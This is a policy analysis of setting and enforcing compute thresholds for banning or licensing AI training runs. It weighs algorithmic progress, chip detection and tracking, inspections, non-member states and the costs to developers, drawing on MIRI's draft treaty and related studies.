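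This makes sense for someone who wants AI to advance slowly and predictably, but not for someone who wants to prevent superintelligence, because growth in the threshold multiplies with growth in algorithmic efficiency. If the ban's threshold doubled each year while efficiency tripled, the effective compute behind the most capable legal model would grow sixfold each year unless the board kept intervening.

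### Limiting research

MIRI would rather stop algorithmic progress than keep lowering the compute threshold to account for it. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. But they argue that if only compute is limited, better algorithms will keep improving AI until ordinary computers become dangerous. They also worry about sudden jumps in algorithmic progress, which would give inspectors little warning, and about approaches other than deep learning that might need far less compute.

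Restrictions could help even if they worked imperfectly. If they cut the rate of algorithmic progress from 10× a year to 2×, a hundredfold margin would last 6.6 years instead of 2.

Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Whether this is right depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. At 60× a year, the compute requirement falls almost eightfold in six months. At 3× a year, it falls by about 40% in that time, and a threshold with a tenfold margin lasts about two years. A government that believed the lower estimates could begin with a compute limit and take longer to decide whether to restrict research.

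PauseAI suggested in 2024 that governments consider limiting the publication of more efficient training algorithms and of methods that get more out of existing models. It also suggested slowing improvements in chips. A limit on publication would interfere less with what scientists may study, and it would make it harder for other developers to catch up. But it would do little to hold back the leading developers, because a company that discovers a method could keep using it, and companies already keep many of their methods secret.

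A ban on the research is harder to verify than a limit on chips. Scher and colleagues think it helps somewhat that few people can do this work, perhaps thousands or tens of thousands. Governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Barnett points out that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that a state might be unable to prove it has no secret programme without opening classified sites to its rivals. Restrictions on people would also achieve much less once AI systems could do the research.

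The scope of a ban is another problem, because a large share of progress may not look like algorithm research. Beren Millidge argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and the experiments by Patel and Han support it. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of improvements in data gave a 12× gain, compared with 3.7× from better models and training recipes. Much of the gain from data came from filtering web pages more carefully, which people also do for search engines and many other products. A ban that exempted this work could miss most of the progress, while one that covered it would reach far beyond AI laboratories. MIRI's whitelist covers methods of selecting data, but only for training runs large enough to need approval.

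### Whether small runs gain as much

The formula also assumes that a new method helps small and large runs equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing modern improvements from a small language model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements gave a gain of less than 2× each, and their combined gain was smaller than the individual results implied. With generous allowances from other studies for better data and other changes, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of less than 100× for small runs between 2012 and 2023, while the trend that Ho and colleagues found implies 22,000×.

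They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time, across a range of sizes. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023, gives transformers an advantage of about 350×.

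On this account, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady series of inventions came from one invention, which became more valuable as developers bought more compute. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the progress they can explain, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and DeepMind's better balance between parameters and data. Their total is 2.1× a year, and they suggest that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. A limit might also make new methods harder to find, because some of the best ones look unimpressive in small experiments.

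Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* applies this to MIRI's ban. It uses an earlier version of the study, in which efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 as training budgets grew, but would have risen only 155-fold if budgets had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. That reduces the yearly gain from 3.5× to 1.9×, and almost all of the remaining gain comes from the invention of the transformer, which can't be repeated. Forethought concludes that a hard cap would last longer than its supporters assume and that the case for banning research is weaker.

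The case for a very low line is weaker too. The calculation that led from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP allowed for two years of threefold annual gains in algorithmic efficiency. With gains of 1.9× a year, it gives 2.8 × 10^24, and with gains of 10× a year, it gives 10^23. The choice of rate alone can therefore move the line by a factor of 28.

There are good reasons not to rely on the lower rate yet. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that they extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. They ran no experiments on data and left out reinforcement learning. Their results for small runs are also little evidence of how much developers can do with 10^24 FLOP, which is about 75 times the largest budget they considered. A developer at that level would already get most of the transformer's advantage.

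Recent models also fit the theory poorly. Anthropic puts most of its recent frontier models at no more than 10^26 FLOP, a level that Grok-3 had passed by early 2025, so capabilities have advanced a long way without much growth in training compute. Epoch AI made a similar observation in February and thought better data was a more likely explanation than scale. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have less capacity to waste on poor text, so better data may even favour small runs.

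Scale probably explains much of the past progress in model design, and a cap would slow that kind of progress. Nobody has shown that a cap would slow improvements in data or post-training as much. Forethought expects important post-training methods to depend on scale too, but acknowledges that the evidence is inconclusive.

If the theory is right, it also counts against letting compute grow while restricting research. Larger runs would make the best new methods so much better than the old ones that researchers would almost certainly notice them. Under the proposal with rising thresholds, the board would therefore face more discoveries as the permitted runs got larger.

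### Gains that need no large new training run

Developers can also raise a model's capability in ways that a limit on its initial training compute barely restricts. One is to distil a larger model into a smaller one. According to Epoch AI, an early example called DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. At the same ratio, a model distilled from DeepSeek-V3 would need only 10^23 FLOP. A large general model would probably not compress as well, but V3 is available to download, so anyone can try to distil it.

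A law could add the teacher's compute to the student's total, as Aguirre would. But AI models have written much of the recent text on the web, so regulators could find that almost any new model had learned from teachers whose compute wasn't counted. A drafter could exempt text that demonstrably existed before a certain date, such as September 2021, but developers who wanted the exemption would then have to train on old data.

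Distillation mainly passes on abilities that the teacher model already has. It therefore undermines a low compute threshold more when the aim is to limit the spread of existing capabilities than when it is to prevent superintelligence. A ban on large new models would also stop developers from producing stronger teachers.

Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* ranks reasoning models alongside the transformer as an improvement, at least on some benchmarks. Ho's review estimates that, on difficult science and mathematics questions, the gain is equivalent to roughly 10× more training compute. By that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and then taught to reason would match a non-reasoning model trained with 10^25 FLOP on those questions. OpenAI built GPT-5 with less training compute than GPT-4.5 by doing more post-training on a smaller model.

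Millidge argues that this kind of training began to work partly because ordinary language models had become good enough to solve some problems unaided, which gave the training program successes to reward. Developers therefore need a capable model to start from, and many are free to download. In the first years of a ban, the limit on post-training existing models could matter more than the limit on training new ones. A government that lowers the threshold for new models as methods improve should lower the post-training limit too, or developers will switch to post-training existing ones.

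Users can get still more from a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem. Most training thresholds don't count this computation. Scher doubts that the cost would deter many criminals, and cites a study in which language models produced working software exploits for about $24 each. The critic of Scher's estimate replied that cost does matter for the hardest tasks today's models can do. Barnett adds that if a model were dangerous only when it used an enormous amount of computation per task, it might have to run on large clusters that governments already monitor.

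That would be some protection, but a model that took 10,000 chips to train can run on a few. If longer thinking made such a model dangerous, lowering the training threshold afterwards would not affect the copies already in use. The threshold therefore has to be far enough below the suspected danger point to allow for everything people may later learn to do with the models a government permits today.

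## Checking whether the line can be enforced

Nobody can tell from outside a building how many operations the chips inside have performed, but inspectors can look for the chips and the electricity and cooling they need. A drafter therefore has to convert a threshold into a number of chips running for a number of days to judge whether it can be enforced.

### Chips and days

The conversion takes one division:

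days = threshold ÷ (number of chips × operations per chip per day)

Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 trains in 8-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed, or about 10^15 FLOP/s (8.6 × 10^19 FLOP a day). They call this assumption realistic but optimistic. At 40% of the chip's 16-bit peak, training would take about two and a half times as long as the table shows. Their figures cover the thresholds of 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and the last column applies the same rate.

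| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 12 days |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) draft agreement would let nobody keep more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. A training run on 16 H100s would reach the Monitored Threshold in about a week but would need 730 days to reach the level of compute at which training is banned. MIRI notes that a two-year run would be unprecedented and might be detected. Large training runs typically last two to six months, according to Erben and colleagues.

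For a training run of a given length, each tenfold cut in the threshold also cuts the size of the cluster that authorities have to find by a factor of ten. In 12 days, 100,000 chips can reach 10^26 FLOP and 1,000 chips can reach 10^24. If a run lasts four months, authorities would have to find clusters of 10,000 chips to enforce a ban at 10^26, and clusters of 100 to enforce one at 10^24.

### What authorities can find

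Sites with 100,000 chips are hard to hide because of their size and power use, and companies have announced many of them. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably track sites down to about 10,000 chips. To find smaller ones, domestic authorities would have to search sales records, interview the technicians who build data centres and require owners to report their sites. Scher and colleagues are unsure how well this would work at 1,000 chips, and they expect it to become quite difficult below 100.

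Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion by considering what is visible at sites of different sizes. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. They cite a test in which a program searching satellite images recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones.

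Electricity records have the same weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, the power drawn by 100 H100s. Millions of ordinary businesses also use about 0.1 megawatts.

Authorities could probably find most sites down to about 10,000 chips if the owners aren't hiding them. If a state made a serious effort at secrecy, even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice. The 10,000-chip estimate comes from a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

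Sales records cover more chips than satellite images do, but they identify owners and not necessarily locations. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. If these were as fast as H100s, they could fill ten clusters of 100,000 chips or a thousand clusters of 1,000.

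Satellites alone can therefore support a ban at about 10^26 FLOP, since an undetected cluster of just under 10,000 chips would need about four months to reach that total. A treaty with a lower limit has to rely on records, inspections and informants to detect training runs between that limit and 10^26. Against a government determined to cheat, a ban at 10^24 may offer little more protection than one at 10^26, and its burdens fall on those who obey it.

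The companies that train the largest models today operate openly and would probably comply. If danger begins near 10^26 FLOP, a ban at 10^24 would keep their training runs at least 100 times smaller than that, and anyone who cheated would still need a cluster large enough to risk discovery to train a dangerous model. The low ban fails badly only if danger begins near 10^24, because a small hidden cluster could then train a dangerous model.

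### Registering the chips that exist

If small clusters can't be detected from outside, a treaty has to require their owners to declare them. MIRI's draft defines a covered chip cluster as any set of chips that shares a building, a fast network or a workload and totals more than 16 H100-equivalents. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would together qualify. Within 120 days, governments would have to locate all such clusters, consolidate them in declared facilities and submit a register of every chip's location, type and, where available, serial number.

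Governments would have to update the register at least every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and wait for the Coalition Technical Body to approve the move. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

Owners could keep ownership of their chips. A large data centre could stay where it is and be monitored there. The owner of a small cluster would send the chips to a monitored facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments subsidise electricity to encourage this, or offer to buy the chips.

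The 120-day deadline conflicts with the timetable in the draft's appendix. There, authorities begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They spend the next two years on clusters of 16 to 100 chips. A government that followed this timetable could be in breach of the agreement for well over a year.

The early stages would still cover most of the world's AI computing power, because most chips are in large data centres. A drafter could avoid the conflict by writing the stages into the agreement. Scher and colleagues consider this option but worry it would give states more time to set up secret data centres.

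The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) concedes that its 16-chip limit "probably isn't reliably monitorable" and says it gave ease of monitoring little weight when it chose its thresholds. President Biden's order asked companies to report clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s, which is more than 6,000 times MIRI's limit.

MIRI can't simply raise its limit on unmonitored chips to make it easier to police, because a hundred chips would reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP in four months. Sixteen chips would take two years. If the ban were at 10^26 FLOP, the limit could be 1,600 chips and reaching the ban would still take two years. Inspectors have to look for clusters as small as three servers because the ban is so low.

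### Tracking new chips

New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines needed to produce those chips, and three companies supply nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. MIRI's draft would have inspectors follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared facility, and would halt production at any plant they couldn't monitor.

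Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip tracking to hold up better under a lower threshold than the search for hidden sites. Inspectors would track every chip whatever the threshold, so lowering it doesn't by itself make the task harder. China's growing domestic chip industry does make tracking harder, because inspectors would need access to its factories too.

Experience with American export controls is less encouraging. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A chip often passes through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and smugglers can divert it at each sale. The estimate is uncertain because investigators know only about the smuggling they have detected.

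If the smuggled chips were as fast as H100s, a buyer would need more than a fifth of them to reach 10^26 FLOP in 12 days, but only about 0.2% to reach 10^24. Smuggling on a scale that hardly matters under a high threshold could therefore make a low one unenforceable. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MIRI, since its agreement would require China to help stop the smuggling.

Regulators could also check where chips are after they are sold. Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, about a study of five categories of location checks. He and his colleagues judged only physical inspections and ping-based checks to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. A ping-based check measures how long a signal takes to travel from the chip to a trusted server and back. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is close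 to the server.

In each of more than 10 million simulated scenarios, ping-based checks detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did. Feldgoise still sees serious limitations in the method. He expects location checks to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but doesn't expect any enforcement method to stop smuggling completely.

American law doesn't yet require such checks. The proposed Chip Security Act would, and in November senators were considering whether to add it to the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the act in March and called its tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

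Nvidia may not share the industry group's doubts about chip tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview with Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill. Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could implement the measures, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The account is second-hand, but it suggests that location checks are closer to use than the industry's public position implies.

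The bill would also let companies meet the requirement with their own attestations. That may be enough for an export agency that can punish a company for lying, but it would do little to reassure a rival government.

### Seeing what the chips are doing

Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal whether it is training a new model or running an existing one. MIRI's draft calls for placing inspectors and tamper-proof cameras in declared facilities and measuring the facilities' power use and network traffic. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work to check that it gives the declared result.

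With current methods, chips that train a model have to exchange data much faster than chips that run a finished one. Inspectors could therefore limit chips to running finished models by connecting them with slow cables. If no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, this last resort is why monitoring known sites can work at any threshold, although monitoring costs more as the number of sites grows.

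Controls built into the chips could replace some of the inspectors by remotely reporting or limiting the chips' work, but they are the least developed part of the scheme. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that controls able to withstand tampering by a state would take two to five years to develop, though cruder versions might take months. Writing more than a year later, they knew of no significant progress and thought two to five more years was still the best estimate. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who also want such controls, concede that hardware changes are among the measures furthest from deployment.

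Research in 2026 has concentrated on monitoring from outside the chips. For example, the conference paper *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect evidence of what a cluster is doing from its network traffic. Inspectors would still need other methods to judge from this evidence whether the work was legal. The paper also does not cover undeclared chips, so it helps with monitoring declared chips, which was already the easier part of enforcement.

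MIRI's draft provides for challenge inspections of suspected secret sites. A government would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, avoids this problem because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's own council vote against it. A drafter should copy that rule too.

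The draft also relies on whistleblowers. Governments would offer them asylum, protect their families and void any contract that forbids them to speak. This could work well against a large secret project, which needs many staff, but only a handful of people might know what a cluster of a few dozen chips does.

A domestic reporting law needs a much simpler enforcement system than a treaty between rivals. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators ask a developer to estimate its training compute by both the formula and the hardware method, then investigate if the two estimates differ more than tenfold. Cloud companies could identify their largest customers and supply billing records. However, about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and the European Commission would need other governments' help there.

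Regulators could roughly estimate a model's training compute from how well it performs, which gives them something to check whenever a company sells a model. A company also has little reason to hide a training run if declaring it means only some paperwork. A reporting duty at 10^24 FLOP is therefore much easier to enforce than a ban at the same level.

### The shrinking cluster

Even a perfect register would become less useful as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues point out that if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the size of cluster that authorities must monitor falls just as fast:

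| Years after the start | 3× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 chips | 16 chips |
| 1 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.02 |

At the slower rate, authorities would have to monitor single chips before the end of the third year. After six years, a chip with about 2% of the speed of one H100, roughly that of a games console, could do what takes 16 H100s today. At 10× a year, this would take three years.

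A high threshold only postpones the search for small clusters, which a low threshold requires from the start. If authorities begin by looking for clusters of 100,000 chips, a threefold annual gain reduces the target to 10,000 chips in 2.1 years, which is near the limit of what satellites can reliably find. The target falls to 1,000 chips after 4.2 years.

Better hardware has a similar effect. MIRI's limit is based on computing speed, so about six of Nvidia's Blackwell chips already reach the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The draft would ban research into more efficient AI chips, partly because a data centre that uses less electricity is easier to hide. Spreading training across many sites would also weaken any limit based on the size of a single cluster.

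If the draft's research restrictions slowed the gain to 2× a year, the 16-chip limit would take four years to shrink to a single chip. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and say that doing so would be "certainly not morally desirable". If the research restrictions fail, enforcing a low line would within a few years require monitoring that even those who proposed the line reject.

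### Watching ordinary computers

Critics can object that the monitoring would reach far beyond AI companies from the start. The draft defines a covered cluster by its speed because no clear boundary separates AI chips from others. That definition covers all supercomputers, even those used only for weather forecasting, and many military and intelligence data centres. Foreign inspectors would want some assurance about all of them.

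Erben and colleagues raise a similar concern about milder laws. They consider satellite and energy monitoring potentially intrusive, and think regulators should perhaps reserve it for high-risk companies suspected of persistent fraud. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether enforcement is technically feasible, and note that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may limit it before technical ones do.

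MIRI responds that the limit would affect very few individuals, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A limit at that level protects hobbyists reasonably well, at least at first. But the Director-General's emergency powers also cover the cluster limit, and the draft already mentions eight chips as a possible revision. Sensitive government sites could have more automated checks and fewer visits from foreign inspectors.

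Scher and colleagues also accept that a government could abuse powers to centralise chips, monitor training and track researchers. But they think the present course is more dangerous for freedom, because whoever first builds a controllable superintelligence could gain unrivalled power, and one to ten people might make the decisions. They would limit abuse by defining the powers narrowly, sharing control among several countries and requiring transparency.

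This is a serious reply to anyone who expects superintelligence soon. But it isn't a reason to extend the surveillance to clusters of 16 chips, because a ban at 10^26 FLOP would have the same purpose and affect far fewer owners. The extra intrusion has to be justified by the danger of models trained with 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP or by the expected pace of algorithmic progress.

### States that stay outside

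A country that doesn't join could train models that members are barred from training, and could attract members' researchers and companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years.

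The draft would therefore deny countries outside the agreement AI chips and the equipment to make them, while members could keep buying chips and running existing models. Non-members could still rent monitored computing power in member countries, unless the members decided to stop that too. The draft's provisions on sanctions and military force also apply to non-members.

A low threshold makes this blockade harder, because a non-member country with a thousand H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. But the resulting model would probably resemble ones that anyone can already download. The country would gain commercially, since its companies could release new models that members' companies could not, but it would need a much larger cluster or much better methods to build something more dangerous than existing models. Members have a fair chance of detecting the cluster, but they might not learn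 about the better methods until the country had used them.

Countries could also join and then leave. A departing member would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender its covered clusters or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such barriers may fail, since North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

### Whether China would accept inspectors

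The agreement can't work without China, and China may not want American inspectors in its data centres. Its reasons to comply could also weaken over time. Losing access to foreign chips would hurt China as long as it depends on them, but if it made enough of its own, it would have less to lose by leaving.

Enforcement inside China could also be uneven. Chinese regulators have little independence from the government, and local officials may protect an AI company that brings their region investment and prestige. But international inspectors already visit some of China's civil nuclear facilities, so Beijing doesn't reject foreign inspection in principle. Persuading Congress to admit Chinese inspectors to American data centres would probably be as hard as persuading Beijing to admit foreign inspectors to Chinese ones.

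Scher and colleagues assumed that the two governments would distrust each other, so under their draft each would run its own verification programme with its own intelligence services. They concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, but they believe that leaders who understood the danger would act.

They also describe a gradual route, in which the two governments could exchange the locations of data centres, notify each other of large training runs, and test inspection methods before agreeing to any ban. These early steps would mostly concern the few hundred to roughly a thousand sites already visible to satellites. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would eventually require each side to believe the other's account of tens of thousands of smaller sites.

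Waiting would make the threshold harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think large secret government AI facilities probably don't exist yet, but that governments may build them as they come to see AI as a military asset. Registering the largest clusters now would help even governments that never adopt a low threshold, because it would give later inspectors a record from before anyone had much reason to hide chips.

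## Working out what the line would catch

Registers, inspections and licences burden every developer they cover, including those whose models are harmless. Anyone drafting a low threshold therefore has to estimate how many developers it would affect and what they would lose.

### Counting the models

Epoch AI keeps a separate file of models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. There were at least 324 such models in May 2025 (Epoch AI, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025). The file had 491 entries in March 2026, when Malik profiled it for a University of Calgary course (*CPSC 573 Final Project*, 2026).

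The totals for 10^22 and 10^24 are estimates. Malik found compute figures for 1,379 models of all sizes, with a median of 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP. About 690 models are above the median and 491 are above 10^23, so the number above 10^22 is between those two counts. If the models between the median and 10^23 are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 630 are above 10^22.

Epoch AI had placed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. If the count falls by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, about 100 models were above 10^24 then. Scher and colleagues put the number between 50 and 100. Both estimates should be raised by about half to account for growth since then.

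| Line (FLOP) | Known models above it | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | About 630 | March 2026 | Estimated from the median |
| 10^23 | 491 | March 2026 | Counted |
| 10^24 | 75 to 160 | March 2026 | Estimated from the counts on either side |
| 10^25 | At least 33 | Mid-2025 | Counted |

The current totals are higher, because Malik's yearly figures end with 2025 and Epoch AI's database has since grown from 3,237 models to more than 3,700. If the same share of the added models is above 10^23 FLOP, the total above that line is now about 560. The actual number is probably higher, because developers train larger models each year.

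The data also have gaps that matter to a legislator. More than half of the models have no compute estimate. If their compute were distributed like that of the others, nearly 1,500 models would be above 10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI describes its list as non-exhaustive. The list concentrates on models that were influential or the best of their time, so it misses many small ones.

The number of regulated training runs could easily be several times the number of known models. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model, but MIRI's draft would count R1's post-training as a separate run. Of the 3,237 records Malik examined, 672 name a base model, but only one gives a figure for post-training compute. Companies also run many experiments that they never release, and MIRI's draft would require approval for any above 10^22 FLOP.

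Any fixed line covers more models as developers buy more compute. Epoch AI expects more than 200 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030, which is more than the 156 that were above 10^23 in May 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the research group GovAI, projects 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. A government that wants to regulate only a few developers would have to keep raising its threshold, even though algorithmic progress requires lowering it.

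### Who the developers are

Companies have developed most of the AI models known to have been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) covers the 81 models that Epoch AI had confirmed above that level by April 2024. Companies developed 71 of them, universities developed two, government institutions developed two, and companies and universities jointly developed six.

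If those shares still held in March 2026, universities working alone would account for about a dozen of the 491 models, and joint projects for another 36. The academic share has probably not grown, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes more than 90% of notable models to industry. A line at 10^22 FLOP is more likely to affect universities. RoBERTa Large, a language model that Facebook and the University of Washington published in 2019, used 8.5 × 10^21 FLOP according to Epoch AI, slightly less than MIRI's Monitored Threshold.

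Start-ups can afford to train models above 10^23 FLOP. Rahman and colleagues put the cost of such a run at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and their list included two Chinese start-ups, DeepSeek and Baichuan. The developers are also spread across 20 countries and territories, including Bulgaria, Finland and Ukraine, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025), updated in August 2026.

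Open-weight developers made a large share of the models trained with between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. Of the 81 models in 2024, 38 were available to download, and 86% of those were in that range. A ban at 10^24 would have stopped only about five of the 38, while a licence requirement at 10^23 would have applied to all of them.

Since then, more open models have passed 10^24 FLOP. According to Tramel, who tracks training data, the Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 2 32B on up to 6 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 1.15 × 10^24 FLOP. The institute is a nonprofit that publishes its models, data and code, so other researchers can study how a model learns. A ban at 10^24 would have made the institute stop at 5.2 trillion tokens, which would probably have done the model little harm. Google's open Gemma 3 27B used about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the same formula, so Google would have had to cut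 its training by more than half.

The biology models that the line would catch are harder to count. Malik found 375 biology models in the database, about 12% of all models with a stated field, but did not break them down by compute. Epoch AI found none above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. At least one, Evo 2, is above 10^24. The Arc Institute, an American nonprofit, trained this 40-billion-parameter DNA model on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters, using roughly 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

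An exemption for biology would protect this kind of research, but it might also exempt some of the models governments worry about most. President Biden's 2023 order set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold, presumably because such models might help someone design a pathogen.

### The objection that a low line is too broad

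Critics of a low line argue that it would burden hundreds of harmless projects to catch a few dangerous ones, or none. The large companies that train the most powerful models could absorb the cost, but their smaller competitors might give up. The public would then lose any benefits of the models they abandoned.

Zvi Mowshowitz made a version of this argument even though he favours regulation and takes the risk of human extinction seriously. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2024) called the Center for AI Policy's first act serious and thoughtful, but thought its medium-concern class should have begun above 10^24 FLOP. He expects safety rules will eventually have to impose large costs, but he did not think that time had come in 2024, and he feared that asking for too much too early would backfire.

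Mowshowitz didn't name a better number for the act, but a month earlier he had suggested figures for the tiers in Gladstone AI's plan. The plan used 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 as examples and would have forbidden training in the top tier. He would have started the lightest tier at 10^24. From 10^25, or more likely 10^26, he would have required developers to protect their model weights, and therefore not to publish them. The lowest threshold he considered realistic for a ban was 10^27.

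His reasons were mostly practical. GPT-4 was already above the example ban's threshold, and he saw no way to stop models of that quality from becoming widely available. He also thought such low limits would drive AI development out of the United States, mainly to friendly countries such as Britain.

It isn't clear why 10^24 was acceptable for light duties in March and too low in April. Perhaps the act's monthly tests were more than he had in mind. He was right that models like GPT-4 would spread, since anyone can download DeepSeek-V3, which outscored GPT-4 on MMLU. But V3 took too little compute to reach either of the lines he suggested for protecting weights. A supporter of a low line could fairly cite this as an example of a threshold too high for its purpose.

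The breadth objection is strongest for open-weight developers, because some licences would in effect ban their models. Under the Center's first act, a high-concern model needed a permit for deployment, and the agency would consider whether the developer could trace its use, prevent access in some places and shut it down. A developer can't do these things once strangers have downloaded the model. Mowshowitz judges that open-weight models cannot meet five of the eight criteria.

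He thinks this is the right result for a dangerous model, and adds that anyone who sees little risk of catastrophe should oppose the whole act. His argument seems fair for the strongest models, but much less convincing for a model slightly above 10^24 FLOP, because people have used dozens of similar models without a catastrophe. MIRI's draft is easier on open-weight developers in this respect, because it lets a company publish a model once inspectors have approved the training run.

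### What advocates offer in reply

Supporters of low thresholds have tried to limit the burden. The Center's first act would have placed only light duties on medium-concern models. Before training, developers would have had to register a plan giving the model's purpose, location, maximum compute and benchmark scores. They would then have had to test the model every month. Mowshowitz found it odd to ask for scores before training had started.

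If a model reached 80% on any of the act's chosen benchmarks, the developer would have to stop training and apply for permits as a high-concern developer. Like PauseAI's limit on test scores, this rule would cover more small models over time without a change in the law. The agency could change the high-concern thresholds each year if it found them inadequate, but Mowshowitz wanted it to remove unnecessary ones too.

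The act would also have let developers of narrow systems apply for a waiver with a form of less than two pages. The act's examples of narrow systems included self-driving cars, weather forecasting, fraud detection and image generators. Mowshowitz liked the idea of an easy waiver but thought it should depend on what a system can do, whatever its stated purpose. Jules Robins, who read the act at his request, pointed out that a tool for predicting supply and demand might need to model so much of the world that it would no longer be narrow.

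Because MIRI's draft lets people keep using existing models, they would miss out only on future improvements under a ban. This loss would grow each year as people went without better models for medicine, education or science, though these might have been safe.

The free zone below 10^22 FLOP is meant to spare hobbyists, and it probably would. Using 10^22 FLOP costs about $21,000, assuming an H100 rents for $3 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak speed. Few people spend that much on a hobby, but a small company or a well-funded research group might spend it on a training run, so the free zone resolves only part of the objection.

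### One project under three rules

Much depends on the kind of rule, as a hypothetical project shows. A start-up with ten employees wants to train a model that summarises medical records on a hospital's own computers. The model has 4 billion parameters and trains on 4.2 trillion tokens, which takes just over 10^23 FLOP. Training on a hundred rented H100s, at the same price and speed, takes 29 days and costs about $208,000.

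The amounts in the table are assumptions. Staff time costs $100 an hour, and each day of delay costs the company $500. The company has to apply for a licence in two stages, once before training and again afterwards, because the Center's first act required a deployment permit for the final version of a model. Each stage takes 60 days, which was the act's target for deciding an application.

| | Report | Licence | Ban |
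|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | None | 120 days | Permanent |
| Staff time | 80 hours | 400 hours | None |
| Cost of staff time | $8,000 | $40,000 | None |
| Outside audit | None | $50,000 | None |
| Cost of waiting | None | $60,000 | None |
| Total | $8,000 | $150,000 | The lost profit |
| Share of training cost | 4% | 72% | Not applicable |

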